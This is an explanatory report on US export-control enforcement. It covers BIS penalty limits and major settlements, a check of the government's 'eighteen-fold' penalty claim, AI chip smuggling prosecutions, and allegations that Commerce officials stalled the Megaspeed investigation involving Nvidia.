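Peters (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. The fixed amount therefore applies to transactions worth less than about $187,000. For an illegal sale worth $100,000, the maximum is about $374,000, and for one worth $1 million, it is $2 million.

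The limit applies to each violation separately. If the exporter in the second example had sent ten shipments worth $100,000 each, BIS could treat them as ten violations and seek up to $3.74 million. BIS charged Haas Automation, an American maker of machine tools, for example, with 42 violations over parts worth $29,254. The maximum penalty was about $15.7 million, and Haas paid $1.5 million.

BIS often settles for far less than the maximum fine. GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, sent silicon wafers worth $17.1 million to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The maximum fine was at least $34 million, but GlobalFoundries paid $500,000.

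Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, got no such discount. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $252 million for exporting equipment to a company on the Entity List. BIS said this was the legal maximum, which implies that the equipment was worth about $126 million. Only Seagate, a maker of hard disk drives, has paid a larger penalty in a case that BIS brought on its own. In April 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million for selling millions of drives to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. BIS's *FY 2023 Annual Report* notes that Seagate kept selling after its two main competitors had stopped because of the rules.

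Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, faced civil and criminal penalties in 2025. It had supplied the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university on the Entity List, under another name. BIS said the technology was critical to modernising China's nuclear weapons. BIS set the civil fine at $95.3 million, more than twice the goods' value of $45.3 million. It could do so because each of the 61 violations had its own maximum. A court added a criminal fine of $78.5 million, and BIS suspended half of its own fine pending payment of the criminal one, so the two figures may overstate what Cadence had to pay.

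Exyte Management paid a much smaller fine than Applied Materials, $1.5 million, for failing to stop goods already inside a country from passing to companies on the Entity List. The difference suggests that BIS keeps its largest fines for companies that sell valuable technology directly to a forbidden buyer.

### The case for a higher maximum

Peters told the subcommittee that the current maximum is "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared it with the law on arms exports, which allows a fine of up to about $1.2 million for each violation.

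A seller who makes a 50 percent profit on an illegal $1 million sale gains $500,000 and risks a $2 million fine. In purely financial terms, the sale is worthwhile unless the chance of receiving the full fine is above 25 percent. Some sellers might take that risk, because buyers in China may pay well above the normal price for chips they cannot get lawfully, and BIS inspects few shipments.

But raising the fixed amount to $1.2 million would only affect violations worth less than $600,000, because the other limit, twice the value, is already higher for larger ones. The change could matter for a single AI server, which probably costs less than that, but it wouldn't raise the maximum for a shipment of 50. For that, Congress would have to let BIS charge more than twice the value. A front company with no American assets could ignore a fine of any size, which is why prison sentences and export bans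 matter more in most smuggling cases. Higher fines would have more effect on large American suppliers, which can pay and have a reputation to protect.

Peters did not propose a figure, but said the administration would work with Congress to find the right level. Bills that could raise the fines were still pending in September 2026, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

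He also argued that his office brings in far more than it costs. In fiscal year 2025, on a budget of $87 million, its cases produced $192 million in civil and criminal penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. Most of that came from two cases. Cadence accounted for about $174 million of the penalties, and one defendant in an aircraft fraud case over helicopter parts sent to the Philippines accounted for about $70 million of the forfeitures. That defendant's crimes included employing uncertified mechanics. Without those two cases, the office would have brought in roughly $30 million.

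### The eighteen-fold claim

On 17 November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments said in a joint statement that export control penalties had reached "new highs", "an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration". The Department of Justice (2026) gave no figures for this claim, but it almost certainly comes from the BIS annual report, which uses the same multiple. BIS compared $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in calendar year 2025 with $16 million in 2024. That is a ratio of about 20, and rounding may explain part of the difference from 18.

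The comparison therefore covers only 2024, the last full year of the Biden administration, when penalties were unusually low. JD Supra's *Enforcement of U.S. Trade Sanctions and Export Controls in 2023* noted that BIS imposed its highest penalties ever in 2023. Seagate's $300 million penalty alone nearly equaled the total for 2025 and was almost three times the $108 million in civil fines for 2025.

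A comparison with the yearly average would be fairer. Seagate's fine and the 2024 total add up to $316 million, or $79 million a year from 2021 to 2024. The 2025 total is about four times that average, but the true multiple must be lower because the average leaves out all other penalties from 2021 to 2023. Newsroom America, summarising work by CSIS, reported that fines had tripled compared with recent averages, which is consistent with this estimate.

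Enforcement has still increased. Including the Applied Materials settlement, the second Trump administration had imposed at least $576 million in penalties by early 2026, probably more than the Biden administration did in four years. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "dramatic" rise in enforcement in March 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Government Signals Intent to Increase Enforcement of U.S. Export Controls* (2025). Yet large cases take years to investigate, so the year of a fine is little evidence of who did the investigating. The number of indictments is a steadier measure because one huge case cannot distort it, and it rose by 45 percent, from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025.

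### Less help for exporters

As fines rose, companies complained that BIS had become harder to talk to. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary, made limiting contact with companies a policy soon after taking office. "I'm not trying to grow communication externally with exporters," he said in March 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek Massive Increase in China Penalties* (2025). He allowed officials to discuss the details of a pending licence application but wanted other contact kept to a minimum. Companies were already frustrated that BIS had not publicly acknowledged a pause in licensing that began in February.

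Outside observers saw the effects over the next year and a half. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that public engagement had fallen and licensing had slowed, and attributed this partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. CSIS also found that government training and outreach had slowed. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (November 2026) called for steps to keep the compliance burden manageable while BIS concentrates on enforcement.

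The bureau's own figures are mixed. It answered 35,516 phone calls and emails from exporters in fiscal year 2025, 4,755 more than the year before, but its two counselling offices together received about 39,300 in fiscal year 2023. The bureau also held nine training seminars for 1,237 people that year, while the 2025 report mentions none. More calls could also mean that exporters were more confused.

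Export Administration handles most of this outreach, so Peters does not control it, though his office has to deal with the results. Outreach won't stop deliberate smugglers, but an honest exporter who can't get an answer may make an illegal shipment by mistake, and BIS can fine the exporter without proving intent.

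## AI chip smuggling investigations and the dispute over interference

Since 2025, federal prosecutors have charged a number of people with smuggling AI chips to China, and BIS agents helped build several of the cases. Anonymous insiders say that senior Commerce officials held up many other chip investigations over the same period. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick denies this.

### The Texas and Florida cases

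Peters told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that his office "punches well above its weight", and cited AI chip smuggling cases from southern Texas and central Florida as evidence.

In the Texas investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October 2025, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors did not say how many chips that was, but at the server prices assumed earlier, it would be about 2,600 to 4,300.

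Hsu went to North Carolina in November 2024 to inspect one batch of chips, then described them on the shipping papers as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The chips went to Singapore and on to Hong Kong without the required licence. The scheme received more than $50 million from China, and CyberScoop reported that the payments passed through banks in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore.

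Commerce agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta on 24 February 2025, but the scheme continued for about three more months. The agents may have let it continue so they could gather evidence, or they may not yet have known how big it was. Authorities seized more than $50 million worth of chips across the whole operation.

When prosecutors announced the case in December 2025, they had also charged two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. They alleged that Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. They accused Yuan of helping to organise inspections of the disguised chips and of discussing what false story to give the authorities, who had detained some of the goods. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

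In the Florida case, prosecutors charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). They allege that the group bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal, and sent them through Malaysia and Thailand using false papers and fake contracts. Two shipments totaling 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, allegedly reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The prosecutors gave no value for the chips but said the group received more than $3.89 million from China.

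BIS agents and Homeland Security Investigations worked on both investigations. The FBI joined them in the Texas case, and the Defense Department's criminal investigators joined them in the Florida case. This supports Peters's point about cooperation with the Justice Department. But much of the work took place before he took office in October 2025, so the cases are better evidence about the agents than about his leadership.

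### Super Micro and the count of 17

The Super Micro case is far larger and shows how smugglers might fool an end-use check. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators sent the real servers to China and showed inspectors nonworking dummies, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Super Micro's own compliance team had recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. In December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, a recording allegedly shows the Taiwanese broker Willy Sun and others moving serial-number stickers between machines. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

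Prosecutors brought the indictment three months later, so any such deception did not work for long. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts and must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Steven Chang, who used to run the company's Taiwanese business, remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

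In October 2026 prosecutors brought another large case, against the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley. They accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) identified him as Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer, and dated the alleged exports to 2023 and 2024.

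| Case | Charged | Pleaded guilty | Charges not proved at the date shown | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Three people, one company | Hsu and Hao Global | Gong, Yuan | December 2025 |
| Florida | Four people | None announced | All four | November 2025 |
| Super Micro | Three people | Sun | Liaw, Chang | December 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer | One person | None announced | Lui | October 2026 |

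The Commerce and Justice departments said in their joint statement of 17 November 2026 that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations. The Department of Justice did not list the cases. The four cases in the table account for 12 defendants, if Hao Global counts as one. EconoTimes found 14 in five cases, including one in Los Angeles over goods labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. If those five cases include Lui's, the official total implies a sixth case with three more defendants. If they do not, Lui's is the sixth case and two defendants are unaccounted for. The government's figure is plausible, but supporting it would require a list of cases.

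The departments also said these cases involved "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". Prosecutors' figures for the Super Micro, Lui and Texas cases total about $2.96 billion. Roughly 84 percent of that comes from the Super Micro case, which has not gone to trial.

The statement called this a strong record of "bringing semiconductor smugglers to justice", but 17 is the number of people and companies charged, not the number convicted. The table shows guilty pleas only from Hsu, Hao Global and Sun. EconoTimes also mentioned judgments in the five cases and a court decision that excluded key evidence, but did not say which cases these were. Hsu pleaded guilty ten days after fiscal year 2025 ended, which helps explain why BIS's annual report listed no convictions over AI chips.

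### The official account of Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a much bigger customer than any of the alleged front companies. Reuters reported that the company had contracts for more than $13 billion of AI hardware from Nvidia, according to International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026). Selling to Megaspeed was legal at the time, but BIS was investigating whether the hardware then went to China in breach of the export rules.

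According to the joint statement, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed for an end-use check and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

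Much of the scrutiny dates from November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence. He has testified that he does not believe she did.

The departments published their chronology partly to correct what they called "inaccurate information circulating in public reporting", but they did not identify the errors. On the two matters most in dispute, they gave no date or reason for the handover to the Justice Department and did not mention any contact between Nvidia and the investigators after June 2025.

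Singapore's government asked the United States for help in September 2025 and later said it had received "limited information or assistance", according to a Washington Post report cited in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). American agencies often withhold evidence during a criminal investigation, so this alone does not show that anyone obstructed the case. But BIS had relied on Singaporean police for its check only three months before Singapore's request.

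### The email from Nvidia's lawyer

On 9 November 2026, eight days before the joint statement, Ana Swanson and Devlin Barrett of the New York Times reported that the Commerce investigation had stopped suddenly late in 2025. They wrote that in August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had emailed the agents to ask for information about the investigation, and had told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary and head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them.

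Companies often talk to the agents on a case, and Nvidia had already received a request for its records. The agents were alarmed because Teter had used their superior's name, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). They declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case "strictly by the book" (Stanciuc, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, 2026).

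The Times relied largely on unnamed sources. A Commerce official described Kessler's reply. Current and former officials, and others familiar with the matter, said some colleagues thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and might taint the case. They said the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work, then took over to avoid that risk. The joint statement later confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, but gave no reason for its taking the lead.

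In the Times account, the Commerce agents stopped work but prosecutors continued the case and acted to protect it, so headlines about a halted inquiry can mislead. It is not unusual for the Justice Department to take the lead, since BIS cannot prosecute. The agents' pause is harder to explain as routine, because BIS agents worked on the Texas and Florida investigations that prosecutors took to court. In November 2026, the departments said they were "working together" on Megaspeed, but did not say whether the original agents had returned to the case or how long they had been off it.

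Kessler's reply suggests that he did not press the agents to help Nvidia, which counts in his favour, but it does not show what he had told the company beforehand. He did not respond to the Times, according to *紐時：輝達疑介入商務部調查Megaspeed晶片輸中案* (2026), from Taiwan's Newtalk. A Commerce spokesperson said that the department had investigated according to the rules and was enforcing them aggressively. The Justice Department declined to comment on an ongoing investigation. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said that the company consults officials to answer their questions, share what it knows and seek guidance.

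Rizzo's explanation fits an ordinary exchange with investigators who want sales records better than it fits an email that, according to the Times, sought information about the inquiry. Publishing the email would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Claims that other cases stalled

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (3 December 2026) made a broader accusation. Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Investigators grew so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began sending cases to the FBI.

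International Business Times noted that CBS cited four anonymous sources. A Lutnick spokesman called the allegations "completely false". In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) had also reported that former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick. They too alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

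The prosecutions show that Commerce did not block every chip case. Prosecutors brought the Texas and Florida charges in late 2025, when BIS agents were already investigating the Super Micro servers. These cases do not refute the CBS report, however, because it concerned dozens of other investigations. The suspects in those were foreign entities, according to EconoTimes' *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls* (2026), while most of the people charged in Texas and Florida lived in the United States. The overall rise in BIS indictments in 2025 is also weak evidence against the report because it covers all controlled goods.

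The accusation depends on why the agents sent these cases to the FBI and what their superiors had stopped them from doing, because such referrals are not suspicious in themselves. FBI agents helped investigate the Texas network, for example. Case files should show whether agents had asked for approval to issue a subpoena or visit a buyer, and who, if anyone, refused.

Officials have given some support on the record to a narrower complaint, that Lutnick was slow to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that his department and others had agreed to put the company on a list of national security concerns, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). According to Public Trust Tracker, President Trump said of Lutnick on 16 November, "He might have delayed it."

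Both men serve in the same administration as Lutnick, so they had little political reason to make the Commerce Department look bad, though Bessent may have wanted to shift blame away from his own department. Delaying a blacklisting is also different from interfering with a criminal case. Officials sometimes hold back a public listing to avoid alerting a suspect, although Megaspeed already knew about the investigation after the June 2025 visit. Nvidia's own ban reduced the harm from any delay, but a listing could also have applied to other American suppliers.

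### The part played by Peters and the acting heads

Public accounts do not show what Peters or the acting head before him did about Megaspeed or the stalled cases. The joint statement mentions neither. The press accusations concern Lutnick and Kessler, although the CBS headline refers to unnamed "deputies".

Peters was awaiting confirmation when BIS inspected Megaspeed and when Teter wrote to the agents, so an acting head, either Kevin Kurland or Ross Kennedy, was in charge each time. If the halt came "late last year", as the Times reported, Peters had probably taken office by then. He did not mention Megaspeed in his February 2026 written testimony, but the omission shows little because officials rarely discuss open criminal investigations.

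The gap matters because the Assistant Secretary ranks between the agents and Kessler. An agent who thought the Under Secretary had compromised a case would normally go to the head of Export Enforcement first. According to the Commerce official, the agents instead forwarded Teter's emails to Kessler himself. Peters or Kennedy could say whether the agents also told the acting head, and whether Peters later tried to restart any of the work.

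### Congress and the position on 6 December 2026

Congress had started asking about chip smuggling before the Megaspeed reports. In March 2026, after the Super Micro indictment, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, urged Lutnick to pause and review all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and Southeast Asia. They argued that BIS could no longer rely on assurances from executives with "a financial stake in the outcome", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026).

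In November, the Republican chairs of three House committees asked Jensen Huang to attend a closed briefing, and Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce had influenced the Megaspeed case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The chairman, Tim Scott, said the committee wanted to establish "who knew what and when they knew it" and that he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records. Warren asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

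In his testimony to Congress that week, Huang accepted that smugglers might be getting some Nvidia chips into China, regardless of what Megaspeed had done. He said the supply chain is "very complicated" because Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines for data centres and cloud companies. This is a fair description of how most of its chips reach their users, but a weaker answer about Megaspeed, given the contracts that Reuters reported. Nvidia had announced on 30 November that it would create a compliance post reporting to Huang and the board.

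Teter had testified the day before. According to Lotz and Pantazi, Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said Teter had admitted to having direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before they came out, and to sharing drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. If Kim's account is accurate, it would raise questions about Nvidia's influence on how BIS writes its rules, as well as on how it enforces them.

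At the 3 December hearing the committee also authorised Scott to subpoena Lutnick if he misses a public hearing on 17 December. The Republican senator Thom Tillis pushed for the measure because Lutnick had already rescheduled once. It passed by voice vote with no audible opposition. Lutnick had agreed to the new date the day before, after repeated negotiations, subpoena threats and White House involvement. Scott and Warren also said they were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board.

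By 6 December the Justice Department had announced no charges against Megaspeed. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that the criminal inquiry targets the company, not Nvidia, though the department could reconsider if new evidence emerged. When asked on NBC whether Lutnick or other Commerce officials faced a Justice Department investigation, he replied, "absolutely, positively not", according to EconoTimes. He added that senior officials can spend months discussing a decision without committing a crime. The senators can still ask Lutnick on 17 December whether he delayed the cases and, if so, why.
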